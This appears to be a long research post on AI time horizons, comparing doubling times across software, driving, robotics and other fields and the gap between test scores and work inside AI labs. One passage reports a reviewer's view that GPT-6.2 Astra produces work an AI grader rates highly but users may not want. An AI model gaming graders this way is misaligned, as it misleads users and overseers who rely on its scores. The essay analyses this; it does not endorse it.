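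METR put computer use about two years behind mathematics and coding in March 2025. If the horizon for computer use was about two minutes then and has doubled every four months since, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. OSWorld's tasks are too short to test this projection well. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon would score about 94% on tasks that take people two or three minutes, and at scores that high the estimated horizon depends mostly on the assumed slope. For example, a score of 85% corresponds to a horizon of 19 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and 52 minutes if it is 0.4.

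### Driving

In METR's data, the 50% horizon for self-driving cars grew by only 0.6 doublings a year. METR used Tesla owners' reports of how far the software drove before a person took over, and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the chance of failure is constant and the average time between failures is k, the 50% horizon is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

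Tesla's record may not represent the field. Its owners may turn the software on only where they expect it to work well, and METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead. Waymo doesn't publish the data METR needs for its calculation. Since 2017 it has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions, but METR was unsure how to interpret this. If the claim is taken at face value, even 1,000 miles in a city would mean 33 hours of driving and a 50% horizon of 23 hours, at a time when language models could hardly program at all.

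Driving needs such long horizons because people tolerate so few errors. At a constant failure rate, a car that completes 99% of half-hour trips without a failure averages 50 hours between failures, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 34 hours. Completing 99.99% of those trips takes a horizon 100 times longer, or 6.6 more doublings. Those doublings take 11 years at 20 months each but a little over two years at 4 months each, so a strict standard adds a longer delay in fields where horizons grow slowly. A failure here means that a person has to take over, which is much less serious than a crash, so these figures don't measure safety.

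### Robots

Household and factory work has some of the shortest measured horizons. A METR note of January 2026 puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. AISI's figure for the same model on security tasks was 16 minutes at 80% success. If the slope is 0.6, that corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50% success, or about 40 times the coffee-making horizon.

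The pace in robotics has since become surprisingly fast. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) let nine general AI models control a pair of real robot arms. The models had no special training and used images from three cameras to choose where each gripper should move next. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a safe, and each model attempted them 20 times in each configuration. The best average score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days.

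This doubling time can't be compared with METR's, because it describes a percentage. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4%, so the score can double only once more. The scores also give partial credit, so a robot gets half marks for putting two of three objects in the safe and leaving it open. Leet and colleagues found that complete successes were still fairly rare overall. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but of 180 attempts to stand up two bottles, six succeeded with one bottle and none with both.

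The limit of 40 moves per attempt also affects the score. Models could usually work out what to do next but ran out of moves, so the score partly measures how efficiently they use them. Models also became faster and cheaper over the same months. The best rate rose from 12 completed steps an hour to 54, and the lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38. No single model led on speed, cost and score. The fastest cost $4.51 per step, and the one with the highest score completed only about seven steps an hour.

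GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video and was also one of the models tested, so any bias towards its own attempts would affect the ranking. A general tendency to grade failures as successes would raise every score, but it would affect the doubling time only if the tendency changed from one generation of tested models to the next.

Tests in simulation show a similar jump, and they also show that much of a score can come from the set-up. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey and research plan from the group Grid Robotics, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of the tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated test of robot arms, while a model from the previous generation completed 0.88% with the same controls. Other teams raised Astra's score to between 38% and 85% by giving it examples, written guidance, better tools or more time. An increase from 22.5% to 85% is nearly two doublings,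 which would take the best score on the real arms over three months at the measured pace.

On broader tests, the best models completed only 17% to 23% of the tasks. In one of these tests, Astra solved none of the 11 tasks that required a robot to walk or move around. Most simulations also pause while the model computes its next action, but the real world keeps moving. When a simulation kept running on difficult driving and walking routes through a city, the share of routes that eight models completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. In one test on a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they take a person.

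### What goes with speed

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists four conditions that have helped AI improve so quickly at programming. The work is already in text, which models can read and write. A program can check the result. Models can learn from decades of public code. And a computer can copy a practice environment thousands of times and reset it easily. Robots lack all four to some degree. They have to infer the state of a room from cameras, judge whether a cup is standing firmly, and wait for someone to tidy up before trying again.

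The evidence is best for the effect of easily repeated practice. A four-legged robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes by training in a simulator that ran thousands of copies of it at once. Simulators model soft objects and fluids less accurately, so what a robot learns about handling them in simulation often fails in the real world. These results show that easily repeated practice speeds up learning for at least some skills, but they don't show how much of the difference between whole fields it explains.

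Automatic checking can speed progress in a field because reinforcement learning can use the results to train a model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a stronger claim by Wei, the "verifier's rule", which holds that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. This remains a conjecture because nobody has a scale for ease of verification with which to test it. The faster progress in programming and mathematics since 2024 fits the rule, but in those fields data is also plentiful and practice takes few resources, which could also explain the progress.

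Training data for robots is scarce. One of the large public collections contains 76,000 recorded movements, about 350 hours in total, which 50 people on three continents took a year to gather. By contrast, OpenAI trained an early programming model on 54 million public code repositories. The difference makes it plausible that a lack of data holds robotics back, but it doesn't show how much faster robots would improve with more.

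Experiments have shown that the form of a model's controls affects how well it performs. One model's success rate at directing a robot rose from 63% to 72% when it could write short programs instead of calling its tools one at a time. But METR's results for computer use suggest that awkward controls can leave a field far behind without slowing its growth. The time horizon there was up to 100 times shorter than in other fields, but it doubled about as often.

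A field's tolerance of error determines how many doublings separate a first success from work that nobody has to check but, unlike these four conditions, doesn't change how fast a model improves. According to the METR note, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. With a slope of 0.6, a 98% horizon is 6.5 doublings shorter than a 50% horizon, or about a ninetieth of its length. At 4 months per doubling, a field that can accept a 50% success rate, because someone can quickly throw away the failures, gets useful work from AI more than two years before a field that needs 98%.

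Scores for robot arms rose very quickly in 2026 even though robotics still lacks the four conditions, which is evidence against the view that fast progress requires all of them. This is probably because general models had already learned to interpret images, plan and recover from mistakes in fields that meet the conditions, and these abilities carried over to robotics. The same models also take the tests in science, coding, security and computer use, which would help explain why these fields have similar doubling times. Tesla's driving software was a separate system, so improvements in language models would not have automatically improved it.

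This explanation is a conjecture. The robot scores cover only three months, and the gains may slow once the models have exhausted what transfers from other fields and need a finer sense of touch or balance. The MIT study of written tasks found broadly similar improvement across job families, which is consistent with general models improving in many fields at once. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change one condition at a time, for example by adding an automatic check to a field that lacks one, and measure whether the doubling time falls.

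### Where task length is a poor measure

Questions about videos hardly get harder for AI as the videos get longer, so they don't give a meaningful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell so slowly with video length that METR would have had to extrapolate to more than 1,000 minutes to find the length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, but the longest video in the test lasted an hour.

One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. METR checked this with another test that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling of this relevant part lowered the success rate of a small OpenAI model by only 0.9 percentage points, and the interval included zero. On METR's software tasks, doubling the length lowers the success rate of a model near 50% by about 15 points. Video length is also a poor measure of how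 long a person needs, because a person can skip to the relevant part.

In SWE-Lancer, a test made of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to the price clients paid. A higher price should usually mean more hours of work, and length does predict success on similar tasks. METR had still not explained this result in January 2026. Clients may pay more for urgent work or for work that is hard to describe, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. For such a test, METR recommends reporting the share of jobs completed or the money earned instead of a time horizon.

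A horizon measured in a single field can be misleading, because a machine can have a long horizon in one narrow field and a horizon of zero in most others. Chess is an example. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, converted the ratings of chess programs into the thinking time a person would need to play as well. By that measure, machines had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost nothing else that people do. Epoch AI acknowledges that the conversion is speculative, but the point doesn't depend on the exact figures.

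Even in a suitable field, the measure can stop working as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, weaker models did worse on questions that take experts longer, but the best models did about equally well regardless of how long the questions take, so METR could no longer estimate their horizons reliably. The few questions these models still missed may have had faulty answers or been hard for reasons unrelated to the time they take.

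Researchers could also measure task difficulty on different scales in different fields. Nguyen and Fithian treat human time as one possible outside measure to tie difficulty to, and suggest that their method would work with others. In robotics, for instance, the precision a movement requires might predict failure better than the time it takes a person. Horizons in different units could not be compared directly, but each would still have its own doubling time.

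### Which fields get tested

Researchers have mostly measured the pace of AI progress in fields where AI was likely to do well. METR points out that a test has to be cheap to run and mark, which favours verifiable tasks. People who write tests also tend to pick subjects where they expect progress soon. METR describes the same habit in its own work, which mostly uses tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within one or two years.

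Because of this selection, the similar doubling times are weaker evidence of a shared pace than they seem. Suppose half of all fields double every 4 months and half every 20, and researchers only publish tests on which they expect the horizon to grow at least eightfold in two years. Horizons would grow 64-fold in the fast fields but only slightly more than double in the slow ones, so only tests from the fast fields would be published. Someone who compared those tests would conclude that AI progresses at the same pace everywhere. Driving, the one field in METR's comparison that was clearly slower, was included because car owners record when they take over, not because researchers expected fast progress.

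METR's comparison doesn't include law and finance. Adding them would require data on how long tasks take people, as well as models' scores. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's approach needs a separate study of these times for each test, and proposes predicting them from how difficult models find the tasks instead. This could make it possible to estimate horizons for many more fields at little cost. But the relation between difficulty and time may differ between fields. A method fitted to programming tasks could estimate that a two-minute desktop task takes people several hours because most models fail it.

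Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of these tests. METR nevertheless thought in 2025 that fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Growing from two minutes to a 40-hour week takes 10.2 doublings, so doing it in five years requires a doubling time of just under six months, which is within the range METR found for most work on a screen. At the pace it found for driving, the same growth would take 17 years. Computer use was the only field in METR's comparison with a very short horizon, and one field is not enough to show whether others that start far behind will catch up in the same way.

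## How far test results carry over to ordinary work

Even in software, the field with the most tests, AI does worse at people's ordinary work than at test tasks of the same length. If the time horizon at work is always shorter than the horizon on tests by the same factor, it reaches any given length later than the test horizon does, by a fixed delay. If the work horizon instead doubles more slowly, the delay keeps growing.

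One estimate for OpenAI's research staff in autumn 2026, examined below, puts the 80% horizon at work at 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than on tests. If the horizon on tests doubles every 4 months, the future still depends heavily on the pace at work:

| Horizon at work doubles every | Horizon after 2 years | Time to reach 8 hours | Gap after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 hours | 20 months | 33 times |
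| 8 months | 2.1 hours | 3.3 years | 260 times |
| 18 months | 40 minutes | 7.4 years | 840 times |

### Office documents and freelance projects

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on realistic office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned documents, spreadsheets and presentations from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI system's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

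In the first results, on a public set of 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's models went from 12.4% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Their odds of matching or beating the professional grew 34-fold in 22 months, doubling every 4.3 months, which is slightly faster than on METR's software tasks. OpenAI created the test and reported these scores itself.

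A win on GDPval doesn't show that a task can be automated. An expert may prefer the AI's report even though both need corrections, and the system gets all the files at once, with no client to question. Results on GDPval also improved much faster than in the MIT study, where the odds of an acceptable written answer doubled only every 1.7 years. The MIT tasks asked for short texts, which models could already write fairly well in 2023, while GDPval often requires finished files, which older models handled badly. Some of the rise on GDPval probably came from models learning to produce the files at all.

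The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month after GDPval, consists of 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The agent gets the client's original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to current agents, but it shows that two realistic tests published a month apart could produce very different results.

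The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as a GDPval task. At METR's average slope, the extra length would explain about a third of the difference in log-odds between 47.6% and 2.5%. The rest must have other causes, such as the drawings, video and 3D models that many clients wanted, which were hard for language models to make or inspect.

### Code that passes its tests

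METR's time horizons rely mostly on programs that check an agent's work. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. In a 2025 experiment, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing changes METR reviewed could be added to the project without further work. Common faults were missing documentation, poor formatting and too few tests of the new code. Fixing one of these changes would have taken an experienced developer 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time needed for the whole task. The model was well short of an automation threshold but could still have saved time.

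In 2026 METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes made for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers sometimes rejecting the original human code too. Their approval rate seemed to rise roughly 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

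If maintainers always accept half of the passing changes, a 20-point rise in the test score adds only 10 points of acceptable work, so a slower rise in acceptable work doesn't prove that maintainers are rejecting a larger share. But a constant rejection rate would limit automation more than a constant-factor reduction in the length of tasks models can complete. If half of the passing changes were unacceptable at every task length, no model could exceed 50% acceptable work, so none would have an 80% horizon, even with a perfect test score. To exceed that limit, models would have to learn what maintainers want as well as how to pass the tests.

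### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI in one task, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR (2026) had already used a collection of rated conceptual arguments to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly, which is easier to measure.

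The reported results suggest that AI models became noticeably better at designing tests within a year, but had not clearly shown that they could design one METR would want to use. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, yet its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The bar may be lower than real usefulness, or the staff's judgment may leave out the newest models. Newsroom America's account is compatible with either explanation.

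This improvement can't be expressed as a doubling time, because nobody knows how far "clearly below" is from "borderline above". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Progress on these tasks may also be slower, because reinforcement learning needs a result to reward, and in work such as choosing a research direction, that result may be unclear or take months to arrive.

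OpenAI's researchers described their own work similarly. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one credited OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, with key insights. Another had the main idea but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers in later training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. Memories of who had an idea are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI's judgement was beginning to improve in a few places and still lagged far behind its coding.

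### Success rates inside AI companies

The best data on ordinary work come from OpenAI, which in September 2026 began publishing its agents' success rates on tasks from its own researchers. The tasks were whatever the researchers wanted done that day, not problems written for a test. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person.

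The September figures covered January to July and showed success rates generally rising at several task lengths. But a task counted as a success even if a person had helped. In the last six months of data, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The figures also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably made the agents look more successful than they were, since vague requests are harder both to fulfil and to judge.

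In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its AI agents succeed without help, cited earlier for tasks of two to eight hours, and reported very different results for different kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for three broad categories. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the figures for technical questions and training environments.

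| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25% |

The odds of success differ by a factor of 11 between the top and bottom rows, even though all of this work is from one company, in a field where AI should do well. Tasks in the lower rows may take longer, which would explain some of the difference.

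The spread also makes the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, and staff delegate equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 52%. If three-quarters of the tasks are monitoring instead, the rate rises to about 66% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. Its September post reported especially large growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

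There was also a shift in the opposite direction, as OpenAI's staff increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes part of this effect, but a four-hour task from October may still be vaguer or more difficult than one from March. People learn what agents do well and become more ambitious with them, and we can't tell from the published figures which change had the larger effect.

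### How large the gap is

Naam used these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's tests and the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He finds that *AI 2027* overestimates the horizon by a factor of more than 100.

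The multiples imply 80% horizons on tests of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. METR didn't measure either figure; both come from the rough rule for converting index points into task length, which Naam extended beyond the models used to find it. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as he presents it, is 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that horizon, the gap at OpenAI would be 15-fold. This is probably too small, because OpenAI's agents in October used newer models, but it shows that about half of the original gap depends on extrapolation.

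Most of the gap may arise because the two figures measure different people's time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in METR's own comparison. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, they would be 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's for the same task, and adjusting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam acknowledges the problem and puts the difference in speed at up to tenfold, which would reduce the gap to about threefold. But it isn't clear that an AI system's estimate of how long "a person" would take describes an experienced insider.

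The remaining gap, a factor of 1.8 to 6.6, is hard to separate from measurement error. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in METR's human times could account for a factor of 2.3, and OpenAI's time estimates presumably have errors too. At 4 months per doubling, the remaining gap amounts to a delay of 3 to 11 months, compared with 20 months for the full 33-fold gap.

For questions about jobs, though, Naam's full figure can be the relevant one. An employer who wants to replace an hour of an experienced insider's work cares how often AI succeeds at that work, even if a newcomer would have needed a day to do it. Correcting for familiarity explains why the two numbers differ, but it doesn't make the agents more useful to the insider.

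Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Even a few such requests have a large effect at high success rates. If one request in ten can't succeed, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall, which makes the horizon 2.2 times shorter at a slope of 0.6. Naam's adjustment makes the comparison with METR's clearly written tasks fairer, but it is less suitable for predicting automation, since somebody still has to notice that a request is unclear. Google's figure apparently has no such adjustment, so the two companies' results aren't directly comparable.

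### Whether the gap is growing

More importantly, Naam claims that the horizon at work is also growing more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. He bases this on OpenAI's results from June to October. Google published data for only one period, so its data can't show growth.

OpenAI reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length at METR's average slope of 0.6, the agents' time horizon doubled every 4.0 months based on the shorter tasks and every 3.3 months based on the longer ones. These rough estimates are as fast as the pace on METR's tests, which suggests that the gap between test results and ordinary work has stayed the same size.

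The slope at work may be changing, though. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the typical lengths in the two groups, doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds by 0.69 in March but only by 0.46 in October. The curve became flatter, and the horizons at the two success rates then grew at very different speeds:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
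| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam could therefore be right that the 80% horizon is growing slowly, even though the 50% horizon is growing almost as fast as on METR's tests. The 16 minutes in this table match his estimate partly by luck, because he adjusted the data and this calculation uses them unadjusted. A flatter curve means agents are improving on long tasks but still fail at too many short ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on METR's tests. At work, an unclear request or a broken tool can cause an agent to fail at a five-minute job as easily as a five-hour one.

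The evidence for slow growth in the 80% horizon is fragile. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a doubling time of 6 months. Naam had monthly data, so his estimate should be steadier than one based on four numbers. But June to October is only four months, long enough for one doubling at the pace of METR's tests, and staff were changing what they delegated throughout that period.

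According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that people disagree about how to interpret the difference between OpenAI's in-house results and METR's. The data so far fit a roughly constant gap for tasks that agents complete about half the time. For work that must succeed at least 80% of the time, slower growth is a serious possibility, and the best way to test it would be to track a fixed mix of tasks monthly over a longer period. The distinction matters most for work that nobody plans to check.

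### Why ordinary work is harder

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and AI, but ordinary work isn't designed that way. Epoch AI gives the example of email. An email takes far less than an hour to write, and language models have been able to write good ones for years. But an assistant answering a message about a possible job has to know whether its user wants the job and when the user is free. An assistant following up on a project has to know what two people agreed in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

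Even a better model can't infer everything that was said in an unrecorded conversation. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording most of what people tell one another at work would raise privacy and security problems and require people to change their habits. Missing context can therefore keep tasks from becoming automatable even while test scores rise quickly. Those tasks can then become automatable suddenly, when a company connects its records to a model that was already good enough to use them.

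When goals are unclear, a model may do the wrong thing even with all the relevant information. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, scores on AI-marked tests could rise without a matching gain in ordinary work. His review is one commentator's judgement of a new model and the early reactions to it, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

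Most jobs also involve other people, whose replies can change the task halfway through. This is one reason nobody can automate a job just by dividing it into tiny steps. Epoch AI points out that if this worked, automating every one-second task would be enough to automate the whole economy. Someone still has to decide on the steps, carry information between them, and find out which one caused a bad result, and this work makes up much of the original job.

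The cost of errors affects how much success is enough. Suppose a task takes a person one hour, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the person redoes the task whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p and costs almost nothing to run, the expected time is c + (1 − p). This is less than an hour whenever

p > c.

Suppose a task takes a person an hour and checking the AI's attempt takes 18 minutes. If the checker catches every failure and someone redoes those tasks by hand, the AI saves time when it succeeds more than 30% of the time. But if one failure in ten gets past the checker and later takes 50 hours to fix, the average failure adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 hours of work, and the AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 88% of the time. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents could appear finished but contain mistakes that took people substantial effort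 to correct. In a field where mistakes are hard to spot, AI can need a much higher success rate to save time than in one where failures are obvious.

### Why adoption can lag or jump

This arithmetic also explains how adoption can change faster than capability. If checking an agent's work takes a third as long as doing the task, using the agent saves time only when its success rate is above one in three. OpenAI's agents passed that rate on tasks of two to four hours between March and October, so they went from wasting people's time to saving it. Many users with similar checking times would start using them within the same few months, even though the success rate had risen steadily.

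Use of agents at OpenAI grew about that abruptly. In May, agents ran for half an eight-hour working day per researcher per day. By October, they ran for 5.7 working days. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest. New, more expensive models could explain some of the rise in dollar value, but they don't easily explain an 11-fold rise in running time.

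OpenAI's staff seemed to value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who used a model from 2024. In another, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These were hypothetical choices by people who build the product, had unusually good access to it, and already did much of their work on a computer in a form that agents could use.

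Other employers have moved much more slowly. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that 3.7% used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. The odds that a business used AI doubled about every 15 months, several times more slowly than the horizon on METR's tests. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI, so it measures how widely AI has spread and can't show how much work AI has taken over.

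Reluctance and poor training explain only some of the lag. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and co-authors in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Asked why, 58% of this group said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work. Only 14% said they didn't understand how to use the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them. Some of the 58% may have underestimated the tools, and others may have had little work to delegate. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. The rest need a person on site or a machine that can act in the physical world.

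## Estimating when a field will cross a threshold

To estimate when AI could take over a month-long project, a company needs five numbers: today's time horizon, the project's length, the required success rate, the gap between AI's performance on tests and on ordinary work, and the time horizon's doubling time. The first four determine how many doublings are still needed, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait.

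### The waiting-time calculation

Let h be today's 50% horizon on tests, H the required task length, and g the factor by which the horizon at work is shorter than on tests. With L as the log-odds of the required success rate, β as the slope and d as the doubling time, the wait is

d × (log₂(H/h) + log₂ g + L/β).

This example uses illustrative inputs and isn't a forecast. It assumes that today's horizon is 40 hours, the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. A working month of 167 hours is about four times as long, or 2.1 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would be able to complete half of all month-long test tasks about 7 months from now. If the horizon for ordinary work is 30 times shorter, reaching a month would take another 4.9 doublings, or 7 in total. That would take 25 months, or 49 months if the horizon doubled every 7 months, as it did between 2019 and early 2025.

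The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. It uses METR's average slope of 0.6 for the success rates.

| Input | Original value | New value | Wait (originally 25 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon on tests today | 40 hours | 20 hours | 29 months |
| Acceleration | None | Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 19 months |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 33 months |
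| Gap between tests and work | 30 times | 3 times | 13 months |
| Task length | One month | One year (2,000 hours) | 38 months |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 49 months |
| Success rate | 50% | 99% | 53 months |

Requiring a 99% success rate delays the date most, but an employer can decide whether a task needs it. Of the inputs nobody can choose, the doubling time matters most because it multiplies all the others. Today's horizon matters least, since a twofold error, which is typical for METR's recent measurements, moves the date by less than four months.

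The calculation also assumes that the gap between tests and work stays the same size. If it doesn't, d has to be the doubling time at work. Reaching an 80% success rate on month-long projects takes 9.3 more doublings, or 33 months at the pace on tests. At the 19 months per doubling that OpenAI's figures implied for the 80% horizon at work, they would take almost 15 years. The 19-month figure is uncertain, but the example shows that whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is today.

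A commenter in the forum thread *interpreting the metr time horizons post* used a similar calculation to estimate when AGI would arrive. Assuming the time horizon doubles every three to four months, the commenter estimated that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks in 23.8 months, then added two years to reach AGI in 2029. The estimate must therefore have started from 2025 and put month-long tasks in 2027. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 is roughly on schedule for this, at least on tests. The additional two years were a guess that no measured trend supports.

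### Borrowing a trend from another field

Most fields have no time horizon of their own. The doubling time is the safest figure to borrow from software, provided that the same causes drive progress in both fields and people can check results in a similar way. Forecasters should estimate the horizon and the slope from the new field. Computer security meets these conditions, and its doubling time is within about two weeks of the one for software. Driving mostly doesn't meet them, and its horizon has grown several times more slowly.

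Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation between success and task length isn't "portable" from one kind of job to another. Their study of written work gives a doubling time of 2.7 months and a slope of 0.093, so going from 50% to 80% success takes 15 doublings, or 40 months. Using the slope of 0.6 from software with the same doubling time would give 2.3 doublings, or six months.

When a task's length hardly affects whether models succeed, extrapolating the failure rate directly is better. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years on tasks that take people between five minutes and 24 hours. At that pace, the failure rate on a field's written tasks would fall from 30% to 10% in three and a half to four and a half years.

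The cause of progress matters because different improvements help with different tasks. In the same study, larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. If developers got most of their gains by building larger models, a trend measured on short tasks would exaggerate progress on long ones.

Ease of checking can matter even within one field. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult programming tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. On tasks from OpenAI's researchers, the 50% horizon in October was about two hours. If this prediction is right, the two horizons will differ by a factor of about 2,000 or more, even though the technical work is similar.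 Fields such as law, where checking takes expert judgement, are probably more like the researchers' tasks.

### The last tasks in a job

Suppose a job consists of ten necessary tasks. If AI can do only nine of them, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, so the whole job becomes automatable only when the last task does. If nine tasks take 25 months to become automatable, as in the original example, and the tenth takes 53 because it requires 99% reliability, the average wait for a task is 28 months, but the wait for the whole job is 53.

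Uncertainty about each task makes it even less likely that a whole job will be automatable early. If each of a job's ten tasks has an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2030, the chance that all ten will be is only 35%. But one better model can help with several tasks, so they probably aren't independent, and the true figure would be higher.

Doing nine tasks out of ten can still change employment a great deal. If all ten tasks take equal time and AI does nine almost instantly, a person who does only the tenth can finish ten times as many jobs. This is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If f is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time it used to take people, the speed-up is

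1 / (1 − f).

An employer with a fixed amount of work could then manage with a tenth of its staff, even though the job isn't fully automatable. An employer whose customers want ten times as much at the lower price could keep everyone. The same formula applies to how much AI coding can speed up research. Kwa points out that writing eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If researchers spend half their time coding, even instant coding would only double their speed.

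### Economic models of partial automation

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. As automation makes tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on those tasks. Whatever is essential but hard to improve then holds back growth, even if most tasks are automated.

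How much it is held back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. It is 0 if the tasks are needed in fixed proportions and approaches 1 as replacement becomes easier. In a simplified version of the model, machines do their share f for nothing and in unlimited amounts, while the same number of people crowd into the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

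1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ)).

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

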